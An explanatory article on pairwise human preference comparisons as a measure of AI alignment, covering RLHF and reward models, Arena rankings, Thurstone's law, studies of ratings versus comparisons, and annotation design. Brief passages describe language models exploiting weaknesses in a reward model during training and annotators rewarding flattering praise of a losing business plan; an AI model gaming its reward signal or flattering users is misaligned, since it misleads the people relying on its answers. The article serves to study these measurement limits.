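# Pairwise human preference comparisons as a measure of AI alignment, and their limits as ground truth

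## What is a pairwise preference comparison, and what is it used for?

A pairwise preference comparison is a judgement of which of two things is better. In artificial intelligence (AI) research, the two things are usually answers to the same request, written by language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone developed a mathematical model for the method in 1927 to measure attitudes and sensations, which, like the quality of a chatbot's answer, have no natural unit.

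*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a typical example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on language models. Two models were asked whether they knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL replied only with the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 replied that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and suggested checking a recent source because political positions can change. The person judging preferred GPT-4's reply.

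The request is called the prompt, the person who judges the answers is the annotator, and the recorded choice is the label. Annotators may be paid workers, experts or volunteers. A label records the prompt, the two answers and which one won, but not the reason for the choice. This annotator may have known that Zuma left office in 2018, or may have preferred a full sentence to a bare name, or liked the cautious tone or the advice to check. Any of these reasons would have produced the same label.

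Annotators do not always have to pick a winner. LMArena (now called Arena), a public website where volunteers compare models, lets users call a tie, reject both answers or leave without voting. NVIDIA describes a comparison tool with five options, ranging from a strong preference for one output, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other. Annotators can also mark both outputs as bad or skip the comparison. Without such options, a forced choice between two equally poor answers is recorded the same way as an easy choice between a good answer and a bad one.

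Labels serve as ground truth when researchers treat them as the correct answers and train or test something against them. In the South African case, anyone can check the annotator's choice against a separate fact, but most prompts have no such fact. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that 45.6% of the requests users submitted to OpenAI's models were for generated text and 11.2% were for brainstorming, while only 2.6% were questions with the answer contained in a supplied text. One of the paper's illustrative prompts asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal. That prompt has no correct answer to check against, so the annotator's choice has to serve as the ground truth.

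### Training models, ranking them and checking automatic judges

Developers use comparisons to train models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning a program tries out actions, receives a reward for each, and changes so that the well-rewarded actions become more likely. A chess program can take its reward from the result of the game. A chatbot's actions are its answers, and their reward has to come from somewhere else. Ouyang and colleagues, who used RLHF to build OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describe three steps:

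1. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains a language model to imitate them. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts here.
2. The model produces several answers to each of a further set of prompts, about 33,000 in this case, and annotators rank them. A ranking of four answers amounts to six pairwise comparisons. From these the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. It takes in a prompt and an answer and gives out a single number, and training pushes the number for the preferred answer above the number for the rejected one.
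3. The language model answers another 31,000 or so prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person labels anything at this stage.

Pairwise comparisons are practical because most people can look at two answers and choose one, whereas writing an ideal answer from scratch is slow and expensive. For qualities such as tone or politeness, there is often no single correct answer to write. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains the reward model as a way to keep the reward tied to human preferences while asking people for feedback less often.

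The drawback of this saving is that the third step trains the language model to score well on another model's predictions, and the training can exploit weaknesses in those predictions. Liu and colleagues describe the usual precaution, which is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty, τ × D, where D measures how far the language model's output probabilities have moved from those it had after the first step, and τ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty limits the damage a faulty reward model can do but does not correct the reward model itself. To correct it, developers can repeat the second step, collecting fresh comparisons of the improved language model's answers and training the reward model again. Other methods, of which direct preference optimisation is the best known, train the language model on the pairs themselves without a separate reward model, but they depend just as much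 on the annotators' choices.

Comparisons are also used to rank finished models. On the Arena website, a visitor types in a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes, and the site then reveals the models' names (Arena, *How It Works*). According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the official ranking, and a statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns those votes into one rating for each AI model. Arena (2026) counted 3,086,586 votes and 427 models on one page of its text leaderboard on 22 November.

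LMArena accurately presents its leaderboard as showing which models people prefer. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the rankings from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, similarly warns that the scores reflect users' subjective preferences and do not measure absolute ability. Arena also passes some of its users' feedback to model developers and lets them try out models before release, so one click can count towards a ranking and also help shape the models in later rankings.

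Human preference comparisons are also used to check AI judges, the language models that researchers increasingly use to compare or score outputs in place of a person. LLM Stats' *Arena Hard* describes a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts on which GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 are the judges. The evidence offered for the judges' quality is the correlation between their ranking and the one people produce.

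A finer check goes pair by pair. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, gives it an exact form:

A = P[ S(x, y⁺) > S(x, y⁻) ]

Here x is a prompt, y⁺ the answer marked as preferred in the reference labels, y⁻ the rejected answer, and S the score that the judge, or any other scoring system, gives to an answer. A is the probability that the judge ranks the two answers in a randomly drawn pair in the same order as the labels. In Li's worked example, the orders match on 720 of 1,000 pairs. The estimate of A is therefore 0.72, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing, and a standard bound places the true value between 0.677 and 0.763 with at least 95% confidence. That margin covers only chance variation in which pairs were sampled. A judge with a perfect score would have reproduced all the annotators' mistakes. As Li points out, the margin does not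 account for errors in the labels, or for a sample of pairs that differs from the situations the researcher cares about.

### What "alignment" means, and why it has no direct measure

People who train and test models in these ways often describe the result in terms of alignment. Here, a model is aligned when its behaviour serves the intended goals and values. Ouyang and colleagues focus on the user's intentions, which include both explicit instructions in the prompt and implicit wishes, such as for the answer to be true and free of bias and harm. The person who asks about the South African president, for example, wants a name and assumes it will be the right one. Ouyang and colleagues summarise the target as a model that is helpful, honest and harmless.

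Nobody can measure alignment directly. Much of the goal is implicit, so there is no complete written version to compare a model's behaviour against. Parts of the goal can also conflict, as when a user wants help with something that would hurt a third person. It may take months to learn whether medical or financial advice served someone well, and people will use a model in far more situations than any test contains.

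Researchers have only partial measures of alignment. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced one on 1 December, an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether models still refuse when users try common tricks to get round their refusals. The index is useful, but it measures whether a model answers, not whether its answers to harmless questions are true or wise.

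Comparisons are also partial because they depend on whose preferences supply the labels and what the pairs are about. Li treats alignment as always relative to a particular collection of pairs. A collection about mathematical reasoning sets a different target from one about safety, and the preferences in either may come from a human population, an expert system or a stronger model. Ouyang and colleagues write that their InstructGPT procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their hired labellers and themselves, and they don't claim to have captured "human values" more broadly.

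### From a click to a claim about alignment

A researcher who concludes from annotators' choices that a model is aligned makes four inferences, any of which can fail. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, identify three of them as assumptions built into RLHF: that the annotator has a preference about the answers, that the task captures this preference, and that pooling responses recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. These three are enough for a claim about what people prefer, but a claim about alignment also requires the fourth, that the signal tracks the goal the system is supposed to serve.

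An annotator's label doesn't always reflect a preference. Annotators whose job is to label every pair will pick a response even when they have no preference, as with two routine greetings. Ghafouri and colleagues call such a label a "non-attitude", a term borrowed from survey research, and it looks like any other label in the data.

Even when an annotator has a preference, the task can distort it. Time pressure encourages snap judgements, and the order of the answers and the wording of the instructions can sway the choice. If the instructions ask for the more "helpful" answer, one annotator may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for something to act on. Even if all three report their preferences sincerely, a researcher who pools them is combining three different measurements.

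Pooling judgments works well when annotators broadly want the same thing and occasionally misread an answer or press the wrong button, because their errors tend to cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this plausibly describes many tasks, especially those in which one answer is clearly better. Differences in what people want do not cancel out in the same way. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this objection to the usual reward model, which assumes that a single reward function can represent everyone's preferences. If half the annotators like short, blunt answers and the other half like long, gentle ones, the average of their preferences matches nobody's.

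The step from preference to goal can fail even when every earlier step succeeds. For example, a user might ask for an opinion on a business plan and get two answers, one that praises the plan and one that points out that its costs exceed its income. If every annotator has a firm and lasting preference for the praise, then the preference is real, the task has captured it and the pooled result is unanimous, but a user who follows the plan still loses money.

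This last case shows why researchers who study measurement separate reliability from validity. Reliability is how far repeated measurements agree, whether across annotators or over time. Validity is how far a measurement captures what it is said to measure. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos too high every morning is reliable but not valid, and averaging a hundred readings would not correct the error. Averaging would help if the readings varied randomly around the true weight, because errors above and below it would tend to cancel out.

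Annotators' errors can be random or consistent. Someone who chooses almost at random gives different answers when shown the same pairs again, so a repeat test will expose the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues note that an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass that test. Finding this error takes other methods, such as asking annotators how they understood the question. Collecting more votes reduces random error but doesn't reduce errors that the annotators share.

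## Why ask people to compare two answers instead of scoring each one?

The obvious alternative to a comparison is a pointwise rating, where an annotator sees one answer and gives it a score, for example from 1 to 5. This takes fewer judgements than comparing answers in pairs, and the result is easy to read. Its main weakness is that people use the same scale differently, with some scoring more harshly than others.

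Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, score two answers to a question about tax. Ana marks harshly and gives answer A a 3 and answer B a 2. Ben marks generously and gives A a 5 and B a 4. Their scores differ for both answers, but if asked which answer is better, both would pick A.

As long as both annotators score both answers, the averages still put A ahead, by 4 to 3. The trouble starts when they divide the work. If only Ana scores A and only Ben scores B, then A gets 3, B gets 4, and the worse answer wins. A comparison avoids this because one person judges both answers by the same standard. If q is how good the annotator thinks an answer is, and b is the annotator's personal generosity, the difference between the two scores is

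(q_A + b) − (q_B + b) = q_A − q_B

and b drops out. Differences in taste do not drop out, because they change q itself.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Thurstone set out the theory behind pairwise comparison in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). One of the examples is judging the excellence of handwriting. Thurstone supposed that a person who looks at a specimen has an internal reaction of an unspecified kind, and that this reaction varies from one viewing to the next around a typical value for that specimen.

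People never have to put a number on this reaction. They only say which of two specimens seems better at that moment. If the typical values are far apart, the same specimen wins nearly every time. If they are close, the scatter often reverses the result. The share of wins therefore shows how far apart the two specimens are. In the simplest version, where all reactions scatter equally and independently, the distance is

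S_A − S_B = z(p) × σ√2

Here S is a specimen's typical value, p is the share of judgements that favour A, σ is the scatter, and z(p) converts the share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If A wins half the time, z is 0 and the two specimens have the same typical value. If A wins 84% of the time, z is about 1 and A's typical value is about 1.4σ higher than B's.

The method needs no physical measurement, so Thurstone could also use it for social values, such as how serious people think different crimes are, as *The Measurement of Value* recounts. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, he wrote that such judgements have no objective criterion of correctness, so the proportions in the law count similar judgements, not correct ones. If choices are treated as ground truth, a 90% win share therefore means only that people mostly chose alike.

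### Tests of ratings against comparisons

Belz and Kow (2010), in *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation*, ran three pairs of experiments on computer-generated text. In one experiment of each pair, people scored single texts. In the other, they saw two texts side by side and moved a slider towards the one they preferred. The table shows how well the judges agreed, using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement on the ranking) to 1 (complete agreement), and how many pairs of text-writing systems had statistically significant differences in their results.

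| Texts and quality judged | W, ratings | W, preferences | Systems told apart, ratings | Systems told apart, preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References to people in Wikipedia articles: clarity | 0.543 | 0.717 | 19 of 45 | 26 of 45 |
| References to people in Wikipedia articles: fluency | 0.760 | 0.725 | 27 of 45 | 24 of 45 |
| Weather forecasts: clarity | 0.497 | 0.626 | 24 of 55 | 34 of 55 |
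| Weather forecasts: readability | 0.533 | 0.542 | 23 of 55 | 32 of 55 |
| Descriptions of furniture and faces: adequacy | 0.471 | 0.573 | 7 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Descriptions of furniture and faces: fluency | 0.676 | 0.654 | 15 of 28 | 22 of 28 |

Asking for preferences clearly improved agreement about clarity (which the third experiment called adequacy) but made little difference to agreement about fluency. Belz and Kow suggest that people found clarity harder to score in isolation. In the furniture experiment, real judges differed as Ana and Ben did. When judges scored adequacy on a slider with no visible numbers, differences between judges affected the scores more than differences between systems did. In the preference version, the effect of the judge on adequacy was no longer statistically significant.

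The number of systems each method could tell apart is weaker evidence, because the preference versions used 2.5 times as many trials as the scoring versions for the weather forecasts and 3.5 times as many for the furniture and faces. More trials make small differences easier to detect with any method. Only the Wikipedia experiments used the same number of trials for both methods, 300 each. In those experiments, preferences did better on clarity and slightly worse on fluency. The fluency result may partly reflect the design, since judges compared the systems only with the original human text, not with each other.

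One objection is that scores must be at least as informative as choices, since two scores can be turned into an order but an order can't be turned back into scores. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They ran seven tasks with 100 workers each, randomly assigning each worker to give numbers or to choose the larger of two items. They then converted the numbers into choices and counted the errors.

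Direct choices had fewer errors than numbers converted into choices in all seven tasks. Workers who compared distances between American cities were wrong 17% of the time, against 46% for the converted numbers. The error rates were 6% and 18% for the areas of circles, and 13% and 17% for people's ages. The gap was smallest for advertising taglines, at 29% and 31%. Taglines had no correct answer, so the researchers counted disagreements instead. Comparing was also faster, taking a median of 84 seconds against 305 in the city task, though workers gave only one answer per pair when comparing and two when scoring.

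The objection fails because it assumes that people compare two items by scoring each one in their heads and choosing the higher score. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a later version of the work, explains that converting scores into choices is fair only if both contain the same kind of random error, and the experiments show that they don't.

Even so, a single choice contains less information than a single accurate score, so fewer errors per judgement do not guarantee a better final estimate. Shah and colleagues worked out the trade-off for d items and n judgements spread evenly over them. With scores whose random error has standard deviation σ_c, the best achievable average squared error per item is

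d × σ_c² / n

With comparisons whose random error is σ_o, the same quantity lies between

0.0008κ × d × σ_o² / n and (5/κ²) × d × σ_o² / n

where κ depends on how widely the items' qualities are spread relative to the noise, and is at most 1/4. The number of items and the number of judgements enter both results in the same way, so the better method depends on how noisy each one is. The theorem does not locate the turning point precisely. At κ = 1/4 the upper limit is 80 × d × σ_o² / n, which means that comparisons are certain to win only if their noise is about nine times smaller than that of scores. They may well win long before that, since the limits are loose. The practical advice is to try both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing.

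Shah and colleagues estimated the true values from the answers of five workers at a time. For city distances, comparisons gave about half the squared error of scores (0.168 against 0.330). Their error was also somewhat lower for the pitch of piano notes (0.444 against 0.508), but very slightly higher for counting spelling mistakes (0.358 against 0.350). Comparisons recovered the correct order better in all three tasks.

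These workers were not experts, and different people did the scoring and the comparing. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, removed both limitations by having 15 specialists in Chinese painting do both tasks on the same 150 paintings. Five specialists were assigned to each category. The specialists rated each painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, and later compared about half of all possible pairs within each category.

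The experts agreed more when they compared than when they rated, with a Kendall's W of 0.795 against 0.697. Individual experts' rankings had correlations with the group consensus of 0.777 to 0.923 for comparisons and 0.714 to 0.870 for ratings, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Some experts also scored much more generously than others, with averages ranging from 2.30 to 3.65, even though they had all studied example paintings for each score level. Comparisons still produced more agreement when Zhao and colleagues converted the ratings into choices on the same pairs. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared directly, and on 28.7% when the choices came from their ratings.

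The study gave comparison two advantages. The experts always rated the paintings first and compared them after a two-day break, when they knew them better. They also spent about 108 hours in total on comparing and about 7 on rating. A ranking from one expert's comparisons correlated at 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons, while a ranking from three experts' ratings correlated at 0.910 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings. On average, one expert's comparisons took about seven hours, and three experts' ratings took about an hour and a half altogether. These results suggest that a project short of expert time might do better to hire more raters than to switch to pairs, but they don't settle the matter because the two correlations refer to different target rankings.

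### Why machine translation moved from ranking to scoring errors

Researchers who evaluate machine translation have used both methods and have not settled on comparison. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, trace the changes at WMT, the field's main series of shared evaluations. In 2006 annotators scored translations on five-point scales for fluency and adequacy. A year later the organisers had them rank five translations at a time, to improve agreement. In 2016 WMT returned to scoring with direct assessment, in which annotators rate each translation from 0 to 100.

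Direct assessment gave reliable results when each translation received 15 or more judgements. As the systems improved, however, it began to score high-quality human translations below machine output. WMT therefore introduced Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) in 2021. In MQM, experts mark every error they find, along with its type and severity, and a formula turns the errors into a score. Scoring can thus replace ranking, but it requires either many judgements per item or experts who mark specific errors. Marking errors is also a more definite task for annotators than rating overall quality.

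Song and colleagues then tested whether comparison could improve MQM. For each passage, the same professional translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, and chose the better of two translations. The researchers measured agreement for each method with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For English to German, alpha was 0.235 for separate marking, 0.359 for side-by-side marking and 0.240 for choosing the better translation. For Chinese to English, the figures were 0.218, 0.251 and 0.238.

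Simply choosing the better of two translations produced hardly more agreement than carefully marking the errors in each one separately, but it took about 60% less time per translation. Marking errors side by side took about 20% more time than marking them separately, but it made annotators much more consistent. When two systems made the same error in Chinese-to-English translation, annotators marked the same words in both 27% of the time if they worked on one translation at a time, and 68% of the time if they saw the two side by side. The separate marking was done in 2023 and the other two rounds in 2024, so some of the difference may come from the annotators' extra experience.

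### Ratings and choices can disagree

Scoring answers and comparing them often put the same answers in a different order. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), crowdworkers rated chatbot answers from 1 to 7, and other workers compared the same answers in 500 pairs, with an option to call them equal. The order implied by the ratings differed from the direct choice for about 59% of pairs. The two methods should usually agree if they measure the same thing with different amounts of noise, so this result suggests that noise isn't the only difference between them.

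Most of those conflicts were mild. In about 45% of all pairs, one method gave a tie and the other gave a winner. The two methods gave opposite winners in 14.2% of all pairs, which is still high because it is about a third of the 41.5% where both gave a winner. Some of this conflict comes from the people rather than the methods, since 13 workers did the rating and another 13 did the comparing, and even workers who did the same comparisons often disagreed.

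The way people are asked to judge answers probably affects their judgments as well. Bansal and colleagues describe a pair in which workers who compared the answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while workers who scored each answer separately gave the denser one a low score for its density and for not following the instructions. In a further test, annotators saw both answers together but gave each a score. The order of those scores disagreed with the order of the separate scores for 58% of pairs. Seeing both answers together seems to change what people notice, even when they still give scores.

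Whether people rate or compare answers can change which training method appears to work better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its comparisons, then had each pick the best of 64 answers from a small chatbot. When people compared the chosen answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the comparison-trained reward model raised the chatbot's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points. The comparison-trained model therefore did better only when people evaluated by comparison, which a developer who used comparisons for both training and evaluation would not see.

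### Pairing can amplify surface biases in AI judges

Seeing two answers side by side makes their differences easier to notice, including differences that have nothing to do with quality. The clearest evidence comes from AI judges. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) gave several language models two sets of answer pairs that people had already judged. One set contained ordinary chatbot answers. In the other, each pair had one answer that followed the instruction and one that looked more impressive but didn't follow it.

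GPT-4o agreed with people 69.4% of the time when it compared two ordinary answers, and 52.3% when it scored each one separately. On the traps, scoring was slightly better, at 87.8% against 85.9%. The difference on the traps was much larger for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was right 52.4% of the time with separate scores and 36.1% with comparisons. Random guessing would have got half of them right, so the impressive-looking answer misled it in direct comparison. All five models that Jeong and colleagues tested both ways did worse on the traps when they compared, though the loss was smallest for GPT-4o, the most recent of the larger models.

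Jeong and colleagues checked 100 of the models' wrong verdicts by hand. In 64 of them, the model correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but chose it anyway. The researchers cite psychological research in which people facing complex choices also fall back on a few superficial features, but their own experiments tested only models, so they don't show whether length and style sway human annotators in the same way.

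Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, found a similar pattern in AI judges of recorded speech. When the researchers made a clip louder without changing anything else, all five judges that could compare clips tended to prefer the louder version, but separate scores showed no consistent preference for it. Fifteen human listeners who compared clips also leaned towards the louder one. The judges favoured a wordier version of the same message more strongly than the listeners did, choosing it about 71% of the time, against 55% for the listeners (counting each tie as half).

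For ordinary answers, comparing in pairs still has a large practical advantage, because AI judges tend to give many answers the same score. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of answers. When it scored answers separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of pairs tied, compared with 3.9% when it compared the two answers directly. Selecting answers by score achieved 21.1% of the improvement a perfect selector would have made over random choice, while selecting by comparison achieved 61.2%.

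Better scoring can remove some of this gap. A language model computes a probability for every score it might give, but normally reports only the most likely one. If it puts 60% on a 6 and 40% on a 7, a researcher can record the average, 6.4, instead of 6. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), using political texts such as campaign advertisements that differed in how negative they were. Comparisons did better than plain scores, but averaged scores did at least as well as comparisons. The case for comparisons is therefore weaker for AI judges whose probabilities are available than for people, who can't report such fine distinctions.

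### What a comparison leaves out

Even a perfectly reliable choice between two answers omits how much better one is than the other, which a score can supply. A label records the same win whether the better answer corrected a comma or avoided a dangerous mistake. Thurstone's law recovers distances between answers from the share of wins, but that share depends on how consistently people notice a difference, not on how much it matters. An answer that avoids a trivial spelling mistake wins every time if everyone spots the mistake, while one that avoids a wrong drug dose may win only half the time if hardly anyone spots the error.

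The recovered distances can be wrong even as a measure of what people perceive. Thurstone gives an example in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* with three specimens, A, B and C. Judges prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, but the step from B to C is 50% larger than the step from A to B. Judges' reactions to the better specimens vary more, so it takes a larger distance to produce the same percentage. The simple formula given earlier assumes that reactions to every specimen vary equally, so it would give two equal steps. Asking annotators how strongly they prefer the winner provides some of the missing information directly.

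Comparisons also don't show how good the answers are in absolute terms. Thurstone's law uses only differences between values, so adding ten points to every answer's value would not change any predicted choice. A set of excellent answers and a set of terrible ones can therefore produce identical data. A developer who needs to know whether a chatbot is good enough to give medical advice cannot find out from its win rate, because it may just have beaten worse chatbots.

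Reward models inherit this gap. Training on a pair in which answer A won typically minimises

−log s(r_A − r_B)

where r is the reward model's number for an answer and s is a function that turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Adding the same amount to both numbers has no effect on the result. Since both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, nothing in the comparisons fixes the level from one prompt to the next. A reward of 3 for a poem and a reward of 3 for tax advice need not mean that the two are equally good, or that either is acceptable.

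### Collecting both kinds of label

Several researchers therefore combine the methods. Zhao and colleagues use comparisons to put the paintings in order and ratings to fix the scale. For each category and quality, they choose between three and six paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on, at levels 2, 3 and 4. These serve as anchors. A procedure borrowed from chess ratings then goes through all the comparisons, raising the winner and lowering the loser each time, and after every full pass it pulls the anchors back towards their rated levels. Finally, a curve fitted to the anchors converts each painting's value q into a score from 1 to 5:

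score = 1 + 4 × s(aq + b)

Here s is again a function with values between 0 and 1, and a and b are the numbers that best fit the curve to the anchors.

Zhao and colleagues checked the result by repeating the calculation with a different statistical model. With anchors, the two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.157 points on the five-point scale. Without anchors, they differed by an average of 0.282 points, although both still put the paintings in almost the same order. The anchors therefore made the scores depend less on the choice of model, but the scores could still be wrong. Both calculations used the same experts and the same anchors, so if the experts had been too generous to the anchor paintings, both sets of scores would have been too high.

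Jeong and colleagues combine the methods differently for AI judges. Their judge first writes an assessment of each answer without seeing the other, then chooses between the two using both assessments. This raised accuracy on the trap pairs from 36.1% to 54.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 48.6% to 70.8% for Llama 3.1, a small open model. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed, at 86.2% against 85.9%. On ordinary answers, the method had little effect on the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, but GPT-4 lost about 2.6 points and the smaller GPT-4o mini about 3.1. The method requires one extra run of the model per answer, but the developer can store each assessment and reuse it when that answer appears in another pair.

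Adding ratings to a study that already collects comparisons can take human annotators little extra time. In the painting study, ratings took about 7 of the 115 hours of expert work, and they were the only evidence of whether a painting was good or merely better than the others.

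## How is a labelling study run, and which choices change the result?

Whether a study collects choices, scores or both, its results apply only to the kind of prompts it used. Ouyang and colleagues took most of theirs from customers who were trying out early InstructGPT models on a test page. They removed near-duplicates and accepted at most 200 prompts per user, so that a few heavy users could not fill the dataset with one kind of task. They also kept each user's prompts entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. If one customer's similar requests had appeared in both, the model would have seemed better at handling new requests than it was.

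Customers tend to send a model prompts that suit it, so Ouyang and colleagues repeated their evaluation on prompts that customers had sent to the older GPT-3. The results changed little.

The annotators hadn't written these prompts, so they had to infer what each customer wanted, and they skipped prompts whose purpose was very unclear. Anthropic avoided this guesswork in an early assistant study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), by having workers write their own prompts. The workers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. They knew what their own questions meant, but the range of topics depended on a small group, since at one point about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data.

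### Choosing which outputs to pair

Annotators have little basis for choosing between two nearly identical answers. The choice is easy when the answers are very different, and a reward model tested on these easy choices looks more accurate than it would be in ordinary use.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study of whether people prefer chatbot answers that draw on stored personal details. For each of a participant's 100 recent ChatGPT requests, a model wrote one answer with access to those details and one without. An AI model then selected the 15 pairs that differed most in ways the stored details could explain. This made good use of a half-hour session, but the results describe those 15 requests, not the average request. Participants called 18% of the pairs a tie, and that share would probably have been higher for 15 random pairs.

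Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank up to nine outputs at a time, which gives up to 36 pairs per prompt. An annotator who misreads the prompt may get many of these pairs wrong together, so they are not independent evidence. When the researchers mixed all the pairs into one dataset as separate examples, the reward model overfitted, meaning it learnt those examples too closely to predict new ones well. Processing all the pairs from each prompt together solved the problem.

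If a study covers too few of the possible pairs, it may never compare some items of similar quality directly, and their order then depends on how each compared with other items. Zhao and colleagues chose 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each category of paintings to limit this problem without exhausting their experts.

### Written criteria and open ones

InstructGPT's annotators worked from detailed written criteria, but the priorities changed during the project. Annotators put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but in the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which Ouyang and colleagues say they really cared about. The evaluation instructions still let an answer win on helpfulness if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medicine or law.

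The same pair could therefore receive opposite labels in training and evaluation. Suppose a user asks for a cruel message about a colleague, and one answer provides it while the other declines. The first would probably win under the training criteria and the second under the evaluation criteria, so a model could lose in evaluation for behaviour that its training had rewarded. Ouyang and colleagues accepted this mismatch because teaching a model to refuse raised problems that they left to later work, such as how to stop it from refusing harmless requests.

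Anthropic largely let its workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Bai and colleagues hoped that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with stricter checks. They did tell workers that lying isn't helpful and, in a page of advanced instructions, asked them to check specific claims and warned them that the model often invented websites. Workers still often preferred replies with links that didn't work, so telling annotators to check facts evidently doesn't ensure that they do.

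Written criteria make the meaning of a label clearer, but they also bring the labels closer to the researchers' views. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes InstructGPT's annotators as extensions of the researchers, who wrote the instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room and selected annotators partly for agreeing with them. Open criteria let annotators apply a wider range of opinions, but make it even harder to tell why they preferred a reply.

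Researchers can recover some of this information by asking annotators for their reasons. DSArena, a website where people compare two AI-written analyses of their own data, lets voters tick reasons for their choice. Sun, Huang and colleagues (*DSArena*, 2026) collected 2,038 votes on 12 models. Claude Opus 5 led the overall ranking, but GPT-5.6 Sol led when the researchers counted only votes marked "More accurate". A study that asked specifically about accuracy might therefore have had a different winner.

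Anthropic's data shows how much the question put to workers can matter. Workers chose the more helpful reply in some conversations and the more harmful one in others, where they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. A reward model trained mainly on one of these qualities did much worse than chance at judging the other. The prompts also differed, so the wording of the question alone doesn't explain the result. Conversations of the second kind continued from the more harmful reply, so they tended to get worse as they went on. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they recommend continuing from the better reply instead.

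In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of how the question to annotators is worded. Their annotators compared short routes taken by a vehicle in a simple game that assigned fixed points to moving, collecting coins and reaching a goal. A person can judge such a route by the points it earned or by how close it came to the best available driving, and the two standards sometimes favour different routes. Changing only the question moved people's choices towards the standard it was meant to encourage, although the effect was statistically significant only in some settings.

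Training people to apply a standard had a stronger effect, but the effect disappeared when they applied the standard to a new game, possibly because they were tired. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite research in which people who believed their choices would train an AI sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it desirable norms. Labels can therefore also depend on what researchers tell annotators about the purpose of a study.

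### Recruiting and testing annotators

Ouyang and colleagues chose about 40 contractors with a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs, wrote answers to sensitive prompts and named the topics or cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and used 75% agreement as a rough cutoff. Such a test removes careless candidates, but also careful ones who disagree with the researchers. A separate group of annotators who hadn't taken the test preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the main group did, so the screening doesn't seem to explain that preference.

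In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) used a test to select people to compare AI-generated images. Twenty professional artists first labelled 600 pairs, and candidates then had to match the artists' verdict on at least 16 of 20 random pairs. Someone who guessed would pass about 0.6% of the time. But a candidate who agreed with the artists on 80% of all pairs would still fail about 37% of the time, because 20 pairs is a small sample.

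Whether artists should set the standard depends on the purpose of the study. Artists are probably better than most people at spotting a distorted hand or a missing object. But if the study aims to learn which pictures the public likes, a test based on artists' choices excludes people whose taste differs from theirs.

Bai and colleagues selected workers by the quality of their writing, assuming that people who write well and hold interesting conversations also judge replies well. Candidates did not have to share the researchers' preferences, but writing quality is only an indirect test of judgement.

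How annotators are paid affects how quickly they work. Most of Anthropic's data came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where workers earned a fixed amount per task, and Bai and colleagues note that this encouraged quick conversations. Upwork workers could earn an hourly wage, which made it easier to motivate them to work carefully, but they supplied only 15–20% of the comparisons in a typical week. Quick conversations aren't always careless, but a worker on a fixed fee earns less per hour if they spend time checking whether a link works, which may help explain why responses with broken links did well in comparisons.

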